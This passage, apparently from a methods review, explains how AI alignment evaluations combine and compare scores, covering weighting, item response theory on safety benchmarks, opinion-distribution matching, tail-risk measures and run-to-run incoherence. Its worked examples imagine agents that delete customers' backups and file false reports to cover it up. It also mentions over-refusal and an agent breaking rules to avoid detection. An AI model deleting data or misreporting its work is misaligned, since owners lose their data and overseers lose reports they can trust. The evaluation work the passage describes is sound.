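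A composite can also count the same thing more than once if its measures are too similar. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models by their average score on six tests of ability. Two of the six had a correlation of 0.96, so whatever they both measure counted twice. An alignment composite with three tests of refusal and one of honesty would similarly overcount refusal, even if all four tests had equal weights.

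Refusal shows why the direction in which a measure is scored matters. Developers usually count it as good when a model refuses a harmful request. But a model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything, so researchers also built tests of over-refusal, which penalize models for refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between scores on the two kinds of test, with models that did well on the first tending to do badly on the second.

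### Scales and weights

In the invented comparison of agents A and B, let w be the weight on safe conduct, which leaves 1 − w for honesty. A's composite is

0.90w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.30w.

B scored 0.80 on both measures, so its composite is 0.80 for every w. A's composite is 0.60 + 0.30w, so A leads only if w is greater than two thirds. The developer's weight of 0.8 puts A ahead, but with equal weights B leads by 0.80 to 0.75. At a weight of 0.8, one point of safe conduct counts as much as four points of honesty, and readers of the headline can't know that they are accepting this weighting.

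Rescaling the scores can reverse the result even if the weights stay the same. A common method, min-max scaling, sets the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose the developer had also tested several other agents, and scores across the group ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for safe conduct and from 0 to 1 for honesty. Honesty scores would stay the same, but A's 0.90 for safe conduct would become (0.90 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.67, and B's 0.80 would become 0.33. With equal weights, A would now lead by 0.63 to 0.57. Adding one agent with a very low score for safe conduct would widen the range and could put B back ahead, even though neither A nor B had changed.

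The alternative is to standardise, which means subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation across agents, so that no measure dominates merely because its scores are more spread out. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation with the final index is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. The dean has in effect ranked the staff by publications. Standardising solves this, but if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the index, against 0.23 for publications, even though the stated weights are still equal.

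Safety tests have this problem because models now pass some of them almost every time. HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into one number. It includes four sets of prompts that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues found that the average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%, so these sets do little to separate the models, whatever their nominal weight. Most of the differences in refusal come from the fourth, HarmBench.

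Weights affect the rankings of some composites more than others. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of draws. The ranking in *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run online shops, is stable. *StoreBench* recalculated the scores of seven models after cutting the weight on business results from 0.7 to 0.5 and doubling the weight on reliability to 0.4, and only two models in the middle swapped places. Weights matter a great deal when, as with A and B, each agent is better at something, but little when one agent is better at nearly everything.

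### When a strength makes up for a failure

A weighted average also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, which may be unwelcome in a safety score. A hypothetical agent C that behaves safely in every run but scores only 0.20 for honesty would get 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.84 with the developer's weights. It would tie with A and beat B, which did reasonably well on both measures.

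Two other rules limit this kind of compensation. The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, giving S^0.8 × H^0.2, where S is safe conduct and H is honesty. A low score on either measure lowers this product more than it would lower a sum. The minimum uses only the lowest score.

| | Safe conduct | Honesty | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
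|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent C | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The geometric mean moves C from joint first to last, while A keeps a narrow lead over B. Taking the minimum instead puts B first. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric mean to combine models' scores on seven aspects of a good life, from health to finances, so that a model can't make up for harm in one aspect by excelling in the others. The highest score among 28 models was 72 out of 100.

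Both rules have drawbacks when a developer has only a few dozen runs. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a zero can occur by chance. An agent that passes 30% of the time will fail all of five independent runs about one time in six. The minimum is biased downwards because the lowest result is likely to be one that chance has pushed down. If an agent's true score were 0.80 on each of seven measures, and the developer tested each with 30 independent runs, the lowest of the seven results would average about 0.70. An agent tested on more measures would tend to have a lower minimum, even if its true scores were the same.

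So the choice of rule should depend on whether the developer accepts the trade-off. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries, notes that even a geometric mean lets a surplus in one area offset a deficit in another, though less easily. It recommends rules that allow no offsetting at all where, for example, no amount of economic growth should excuse environmental damage. A developer who thinks no amount of helpfulness excuses deleting a customer's backups could likewise set a minimum standard for safe conduct before averaging anything else.

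### Sampling error in a composite

A composite inherits the random error of its parts. For a weighted average of safe conduct S and honesty H, the variance is

w² Var(S) + (1 − w)² Var(H) + 2w(1 − w) Cov(S, H).

Var(S) and Var(H) are the squared standard errors of the two averages. The covariance, Cov(S, H), describes whether their errors tend to go together. It is zero if the developer measured safe conduct and honesty in separate, unrelated runs, but it may not be if one set of runs supplied both grades. For example, an agent that deletes the backups may then lie about it, in which case an unlucky set of runs lowers both scores. The covariance is then positive, and the composite is less certain than the two standard errors alone would suggest.

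This example assumes that honesty was also a pass-or-fail measure with 30 separate runs per agent, and that all runs are independent. A's standard errors are 0.055 for safe conduct and 0.089 for honesty, so the formula gives its composite a standard error of 0.047. B's composite has a standard error of 0.060. A's lead of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.077 and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.19. If A's two scores came from the same runs and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of A's composite would rise to 0.055. With a correlation of −0.5, it would fall to 0.038.

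This calculation treats w as a known constant, but changing w from 0.5 to 0.8 turns A's deficit of 0.05 into a lead of 0.04. Extra runs would not reduce the uncertainty about w. An interval for the composite therefore shows only how far the result might move if the developer repeated the test with the same formula.

### Eight safety benchmarks, three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, investigated whether safety tests measure a common property, using 192 language models and eight benchmarks. The benchmarks measure alignment in the sense of behaving as intended. Five test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the others test over-refusal, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. The researchers collected one response from each model to each available item, over 5,000 items in all, and graded each response as pass or fail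 using the benchmark's own method.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who answered different questions. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. The version in this study, the two-parameter logistic model, is

P(x = 1) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here x is one model's result on one item, and it equals 1 if the benchmark rewards the response. The model's ability is θ, although on a refusal test "ability" just means a tendency to refuse. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

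For example, suppose one model's ability is 1 unit above an item's difficulty and another's is 1 unit below. If a is 2, their chances of passing are 88% and 12%, so a single response is strong evidence of which model is more able. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and a response is much weaker evidence. An ordinary pass rate counts both items equally.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis searches for a smaller number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69%, and three 77%. A single "safety" factor fitted badly by every criterion they used.

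| Factor, as the researchers named it | Benchmarks | Method of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated negatively with both (between −0.67 and −0.77). Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

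The evidence against a single factor is strong, but it is less certain that there are three. A second analysis, of the individual items, favoured two or three factors depending on the criterion, and the researchers say they cannot cleanly decide between them. The factors also correspond to the grading methods, as the table shows. This could be a coincidence, but Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with LLM judges resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so part of the pattern may come from the graders. The conflict between refusal and over-refusal is better supported, because both studies found it with different sets of models and benchmarks.

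Even one benchmark can mix several properties. Stewart and colleagues applied similar methods to HarmBench results from 81 models. They predicted held-back results better when they gave each model separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text than when they used any single ability they tried. The copyright items stood out most, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on whether a model memorised it. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability also had different chances of passing 13 of the 398 items. Only one such item remained when the three kinds of request were scored separately, so some apparent differences between developers may come from combining them in one score.

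The August study also shows how much the direction of scoring matters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, with an average correlation of −0.18 among the three. A selection of 25 items reproduced the ranking of models on this composite with a correlation of 0.79. They then reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counted as a pass on all three. The average correlation rose to 0.78, so the benchmarks no longer cancelled each other out, and a selection of 25 items reproduced the new composite's ranking with a correlation of 0.96.

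The reversed composite is coherent, but it gives a model points for refusing harmless requests. It measures strictness well but is a poor measure of what most developers want. A composite can therefore become less useful as a target even as it gains construct validity, in the sense of measuring one trait.

The study also found that adaptive testing can make short tests more accurate. In adaptive testing, the tester estimates a model's ability after each response and then picks the item most informative at that level. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing, so the best items discriminate sharply and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten such items estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated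 with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

A developer with 30 runs of homemade scenarios can't use this shortcut, because someone must first learn which items are informative. The researchers did that with three quarters of their models, well over 100, and tested the method on the rest. Even that many models were barely enough. When they split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. The developer of agent A has much less data, with only six new scenarios and two agents. A short test that reproduces a benchmark's score also reproduces the benchmark's flaws.

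Unlike a plain average, the fitted model also predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass, so an odd pattern stands out even if the total looks normal. When the researchers told some models to be extremely cautious on only certain items, this check detected at least 80% of the cases. It detected only 35% when the models were cautious on everything, because they then looked like ordinary strict models.

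### Composites as declared value judgements

People who build composites can fairly reply to much of this that they never claimed to measure a single trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs. The total can be useful even if the signs aren't correlated. Social scientists call such parts formative indicators, because they make up the total instead of being symptoms of one hidden cause. According to *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, agreement among formative indicators is not a test of validity. The relevant evidence is whether the parts cover the subject, whether each one belongs, how the total relates to outside outcomes, and how much it changes when one part is left out. The idea has critics, as *A widely used corporate digital-transformation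 index is not fully measurement-invariant* notes, but it fits alignment scores fairly well. A developer may want an agent that both refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones precisely because the two are hard to combine.

On this view, a composite expresses its author's values. The OECD handbook calls weights "value judgements" whatever method produced them, and notes that equal weighting also assigns weights. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes benchmarks in general as encoding trade-offs between competing values. In the flourishing benchmark, for example, Hilliard and colleagues took six of their seven dimensions from a Harvard researcher's framework and added faith and spirituality, which that researcher had treated as a path to a good life rather than part of one. Because they disclose this, readers who disagree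 with the addition can set that dimension aside.

The reply works only if the author publishes what others need in order to disagree: the weights, the component scores and a sensitivity analysis. With all the component scores, anyone can recompute a weighted average using their own weights. In the sensitivity analysis, the author does the most important recalculations by changing the weights, the scales and the combining rule and dropping one measure at a time, then reports which rankings stay the same. *StoreBench* comes close to this standard because it publishes its weights, average component scores and alternative rankings. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, reports that changing the weights or switching to a geometric mean moves some countries noticeably, mostly in the middle of the table. Where this happens, *Conditions and methods for creating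 composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) advises authors to ask whether a single composite is justified, and to print the separate indicators beside it.

For agent A, the analysis can be reported in one sentence: "A leads B if safe conduct gets more than two thirds of the weight." This claim is weaker than "A is better aligned", but it is true of the observed scores and useful to readers. The developer should also fix the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise it can choose a weight above two thirds for safe conduct, and the composite will reflect only the developer's preference for its own agent. A team that needs a rough number to guide its own research can be less strict about this than one advertising a product.

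Anthropic's audit only partly meets the standard. The company publishes scores on separate dimensions, but the overall score comes from a judge model rather than a formula, so nobody can calculate how the ranking would change if, for example, dishonesty counted for more. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a weighted average of the dimensions next to the judge's overall score.

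## The case for comparing whole distributions

Even a developer who publishes every component of a composite score usually publishes averages. Two agents with the same average can behave very differently, so some researchers would describe the full distribution of an agent's results instead. Different features of the distribution matter to different people. Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents want the answers to vary as a real population's do, while people who worry about accidents want to know how bad the worst runs are. A developer repairing an agent may care more about whether it fails every time in a certain situation or only occasionally.

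### Matching a human population

Distributional alignment is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches a target spread, usually that of a human population. This is "alignment" in the second sense, resemblance to people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a score for it that other researchers still use. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine language models and compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of people who had chosen it.

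For one question, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The final score is the average over all questions. To find W, number the answers in order and imagine each distribution as piles of probability standing on those numbers. W is the least total movement (amount multiplied by distance) that turns one set of piles into the other. It can't exceed N − 1, which it reaches when all the people choose the answer at one end and the model always chooses the other end. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1.

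Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, while the agent always answers 3. Both averages are 3, so a comparison of averages shows perfect agreement, even though no person gave the agent's answer. To turn the agent's distribution into the people's, half of the probability has to move down two steps and the other half up two steps. The distance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

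OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues point out that comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though it left out the disagreements among them.

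The score needs a reference point, because even careless answers can score well. In the example above, an agent that chose each of the five answers equally often, regardless of the question, would score 0.80. This may partly explain why ada, an early model without human-feedback training, scored higher than the other eight models with every ideological and income group. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also computed the score between groups of people. Most models matched the US population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All 60 demographic groups in the study matched the whole population better than any model did.

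Later figures need the same caution. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used the score with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and morals. GPT-5 had the highest average over 66 countries and regions, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States but 0.79 with Egypt. The models stated their distributions as lists of percentages. A model that writes "31%" next to an answer won't necessarily give that answer in 31% of runs, so a tester who wants to know how an agent behaves has to run it repeatedly and count its answers.

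### Other distances

The Wasserstein distance makes sense only if the answers have an order. For answers without one, such as a choice between political parties, Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is the average of them, the distance is

√( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ).

KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all the answers, where p and m are the probabilities that P and M give to an answer. The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common, however close together those answers may be. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score comparable to the one above. For the population split between 1 and 5, the two scores rate agents quite differently:

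| Agent's answers | Gap in averages | Wasserstein score | Jensen–Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Each answer equally often | 0 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that answers 2 and 4 gets a good Wasserstein score for being close, but a Jensen–Shannon score of zero. The Wasserstein score is clearly more sensible if 1 means "strongly disagree" and 2 means "disagree", but the Jensen–Shannon score is the better choice if the numbers stand for parties, because the distance between them is then meaningless.

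A third measure, the Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance, treats both distributions as bell curves. On a single scale its square is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The first term is the gap in means and the second is the gap in spread. The people in the example have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. For the agent that always answers 3, the squared distance is 0 + 4, all of it from the spread. For the agent that always answers 1, it is 4 + 4. The formula separates two agents that the ordinary Wasserstein score rated the same, and it shows what each got wrong. However, it uses only the mean and the spread, so it can't tell a population with two opposed camps from one with a single broad peak if these two figures agree.

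### Where models reproduce the effect but not the spread

The distinction matters in practice because researchers have begun to use language models in place of human subjects. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, with the same instructions and number of observations as in the human studies. They checked whether the models' data showed the original human effect, in the same direction and with a p-value below 0.01. They also used Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of the models' decisions was from that of the human decisions. For one strong model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, they examined whether this distance came mainly from a difference in the mean or in the spread.

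| Task | Effect in people | Models showing it, of 11 | Main mismatch, LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Overreaction in stable conditions, underreaction in unstable ones | 11 | Spread |
| Sharing a private forecast with a supplier | Suppliers respond to claims they can't verify | 10 | Mixed |
| Ordering stock at high or low profit | Orders too small at high profit, too large at low profit | 9 | Spread |
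| Ordering stock with one's own or customers' money | Larger orders with one's own money | 7 | Mixed |
| Setting a reserve price for an auction | Higher price with more bidders | 5 | Spread |
| Bidding with feedback on past auctions | Lower bids with fuller feedback | 5 | Mean |
| Agreeing a supply contract | Better results if the terms look like a discount | 5 | Mixed |
| Running a four-stage supply chain | Steadier orders with shared stock data | 2 | Spread |
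| Buying a product with a waiting list | Informed buyers change what a short or long wait suggests | 0 | Mean |

The models did best on tasks with one decision-maker and worst on the two tasks with four. But all 11 models' distributions differed substantially from the human ones, including in experiments where the models reproduced the effect. In the high-profit ordering task, people's orders covered a wide range, whereas even the strong models repeatedly gave the same few values. In four of the nine experiments, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance between LLaMA's distribution and the human one. A manager who used such a model to plan stock levels might get the average order about right and still be unprepared for unusually large or small orders.

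Asking LLaMA to explain its reasoning first often moved the average closer to the human one but did little for the spread. Changing the sampling settings, such as the temperature, worked more reliably. But people differ because they have different experience and habits, and making one model's answers more random can imitate the amount of variation without reproducing its causes.

These models are now several generations old, but later studies have found similar problems. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked fairly well how the quantities people bought changed between conditions (correlation 0.77), but no model matched the distribution of quantities as well as a simple baseline built from the overall human distribution. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a model gave almost the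 same distribution of survey answers each time, and that this distribution differed from the human one. More runs would therefore not have closed the gap.

A change can even improve individual predictions while making the population less realistic, a problem that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, had agents imitate real users of review, discussion and travel sites. Prompting the agents to do a moderate amount of reasoning about psychology raised the share of users' review ratings they predicted correctly from 36% to 43%. But the variance of the values the simulated population expressed fell from 7% above the human figure to 35% below it.

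### When the average catches most of the gap

The spread isn't always the main problem. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey. They repeated each item in 625 invented contexts that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and scored about 95,000 human respondents on the same values.

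In one study, no two national populations were more than 0.484 apart by Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance. Most models were farther than that from even the most similar country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the gap in means, so a comparison of averages would have detected nearly all of it.

Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the least varied national population. This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers scored people and models differently. A person's scores come from the answers that person gave. For a model, the researchers averaged all possible answers in each context, weighted by their probability. This averaging removes some of the variation, so the models' narrow spread may be partly a product of the method.

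The two studies suggest that a developer can't know in advance whether comparing averages is enough. The average was a poor guide to the size of people's stock orders, because models often had roughly the right centre but too little variation. Comparing averages would have revealed the models' error on broad values, where their centre was in the wrong place.

### Whether people are the right target

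All of these measures rest on the assumption that matching people is desirable. Santurkar and colleagues describe their score as a probe and warn against optimising it indiscriminately. A model that matched some groups perfectly would also reproduce their racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. In a later policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues add that steering a model towards one group's opinions can worsen polarisation and create echo chambers. Liu and colleagues propose the average human distribution as the ideal goal, since no model can match every country. But a worldwide average may be far from the views of any country.

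The objection matters little to a market researcher who wants to predict what customers will say, including their prejudices. It seems decisive against a score for safe conduct, because an agent that lied as often as people do would match them perfectly. The natural target for an agent's conduct is a distribution in which every run is safe. The distance to that target is the average amount of harm, or the failure rate when runs are graded pass or fail. Distributional alignment measured this way therefore gives no information about agents A and B beyond the average.

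### Plausible answers from implausible people

A model can also match the distribution of answers to every question and still misrepresent how people's answers go together. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half supports neither. A model that answers each question by a separate coin toss for each simulated person would match both distributions on average, but about half of its simulated people would support one without the other.

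Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of how well a simulated population covers a real one. They treat each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point, find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person, and take the 95th percentile of those distances. They then divide this by the same figure computed among the real people. A result of 1 means that the simulated population covers the real one about as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean that it leaves out some kinds of people.

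| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey, US sample | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model with correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six language models did worse than a baseline that draws every answer independently, ignoring any connection between a person's opinions. The comparison somewhat favors the two statistical baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they used for the test. Larger models and other settings closed part of the gap, but none beat the baseline that includes correlations between answers.

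Simulated respondents can score well on each question separately and still miss how the answers relate to each other. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), another audit of simulated respondents, drawing each answer independently was the strongest baseline on the distribution of each answer and the weakest on correlations between answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends checking both. However, improving one can harm the other. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a model trained to produce a person's answers in sequence captured the relationships between answers better but usually matched the individual questions less well.

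How often an agent's failures occur together also matters. Suppose an agent deletes backups in 10% of runs and gives a false report in 10% of runs. If these are different runs, its owner will at least hear about the deletions. If they are the same runs, the agent covers up every deletion. The separate failure rates are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting the runs with both failures.

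### The worst outcomes

Evaluators can also use the distribution to look for rare disasters, which requires no human target. Suppose a judge grades harm from 0 to 1. Agent D scores 0.1 in every run, while agent E scores 0 in nine runs out of ten and 1.0 in the tenth. Both average 0.1. If 0.1 is an untidy folder and 1.0 is a lost database, most users would choose D.

The 95% quantile of harm, called the value at risk in finance, is the smallest level that at least 95% of runs stay at or below. It is 0.1 for D and 1.0 for E. But quantiles can mislead because they don't reflect how bad the results beyond them are. E's 90% quantile is 0, since exactly 90% of its runs are harmless, so E looks better than D at that level.

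Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging the harm over the worst share of runs. In symbols,

CVaR at level α = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫ q(u) du, for u from α to 1,

where q(u) is the quantile at level u. At α = 0.9, this is the average over the worst tenth of runs, which is 0.1 for D and 1.0 for E. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies both measures to combinations of language-model agents and notes that CVaR is the more sensitive to extreme losses.

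| | Mean | 90% quantile | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent E | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

CVaR averages the scores of the worst runs, and evaluators have to choose what share of runs to include. A smaller share gives the worst runs more weight, and at 100% CVaR equals the mean. Like choosing the weights in a composite, this is a value judgement that evaluators should make before they see the results.

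Stochastic dominance compares agents without requiring such a choice. One agent dominates another if, at every level of harm, it is no more likely to exceed that level, and at some level it is less likely. Its mean, quantiles and CVaR are then all at least as good. D does not dominate E in this sense, because D is more likely to do harm above 0.05, while E is more likely to do harm above 0.5. A weaker form, second-order dominance, compares the agents' average harm over their worst runs, for every possible share of runs counted as worst. D's average is never higher than E's and is often lower, so D dominates E in this weaker sense. Anyone who thinks one large harm is worse than ten small ones with the same total should prefer D. In many real comparisons neither form will hold, and the choice of agent then depends on how much the user fears the worst cases.

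*SHARP*, by Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), uses CVaR as its main measure of social harm. It covers 11 models and 901 prompts on sensitive subjects. Three LLM judges graded every response for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable information. The researchers combined the four grades into

H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k),

so that one severe fault is enough to bring H close to 1. They then took −ln(1 − H), which stretches the top of the scale: an H of 0.90 becomes 2.3 and an H of 0.99 becomes 4.6. The CVaR is the average of this figure over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

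Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages understate the differences between models in the worst cases. Their best example is a pair of models with nearly equal means, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.45. Claude had the heavier tail, with a CVaR of 3.78 against 3.50. These are the only two of the 11 models that change order when ranked by CVaR instead of the mean. The rankings are probably so similar because the worst prompts already contribute so much to the mean on this stretched scale. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst 5% of prompts contribute about 42% of it.

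So in this data set, the tail measure adds little to the ranking. It is more useful for setting a limit on worst-case harm and excluding every model that exceeds it, as Abhishek and colleagues recommend. A buyer can't tell from a model's rank whether the model is acceptable at all.

Their tail is also measured across prompts, with one response to each, so it mostly reflects which subjects a model handles badly. It would probably miss a prompt that produces a bad response once in a thousand attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that even rare failures will occur when people query models billions of times a day, but finding them in a small test is a separate and harder problem.

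An agent's tail risk can also be measured across the steps of a task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) records a risk cost for every step of a workflow and plots how high the cost rises in the riskiest few percent of steps. With all four language models tested, the curves rose steeply for the existing methods and stayed low for the study's own method. These scores are self-reported, but the full curve at least lets readers choose their own cut-off.

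Comparing whole distributions doesn't help if the grades are only pass or fail. Agent A failed 10% of its runs and agent B failed 20%, so the worst 5% of runs are all failures for both, and their CVaR is identical. To measure the tail, a developer needs the judge to grade how serious each failure was, which is harder than grading pass or fail.

### Differences between runs

Pass-or-fail grades can still reveal something that the average leaves out, provided the developer runs each scenario several times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

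error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, the distance between its average behaviour and the intended behaviour. Variance measures how much the model departs from its own average from one run to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

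Agent A shows how this works. Suppose that in one scenario the agent behaves safely with probability p, and the target is 1. Using squared error, the bias² is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and they add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. If all three of A's failures were in the backup scenario, then p is 0.4 there and 1 everywhere else. The bias² is 0.36 and the variance is 0.24, so the incoherence is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4. If the failures were in three different scenarios, p is 0.8 in each of those. The bias² adds up to 0.12 and the variance to 0.48, and the incoherence is 0.8. A's average is 0.90 in both cases. (This treats shares observed in five runs as if they were exact.)

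The right fix depends on how an agent's failures are distributed. A developer whose agent usually deletes backups can look for the cause in the agent's instructions or training. If the agent instead makes occasional mistakes in many situations, a second check before any irreversible action may help more.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench), and questions about advanced AI risks, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they based the decomposition on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

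The clearest finding was that incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The samples with longer reasoning were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

The effect of model size was less consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as incoherent or became more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than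 they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for the 2025 models they tested and for tasks with a clear right answer, but it is less informative about deliberate misbehaviour. An agent that broke the rules in only one of 20 runs to avoid detection would also have a high incoherence score, because the measure describes the pattern of outcomes and not their cause. The researchers also acknowledge that bias has no clear meaning without a well-defined target, so for open-ended safety questions they could measure only how much the answers varied.

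Averaging E answers to the same question reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size, as theory predicts. This works for exam questions, but not for an action such as deleting a folder, which an agent takes only once.

Whether variation between runs is desirable also depends on which of the two meanings of alignment is used. An agent that imitates a divided population should vary its answers, but if a test checks whether an agent deletes backups, any variation in the outcome means that some runs went wrong.

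### A distance is still one number

A distance between distributions still compresses the data into one number, as an average does. In the population split between 1 and 5, the agent that always answers 3 and the agent that always answers 1 both get a Wasserstein score of 0.50, though the first is midway between the two groups and the second agrees completely with one of them. The published score is also an average over questions, so good matches on some questions can offset bad ones on others, as in a composite. CVaR and incoherence can also hide differences between agents. For example, an incoherence of 0.4 could describe an agent that fails constantly or one that almost never fails.

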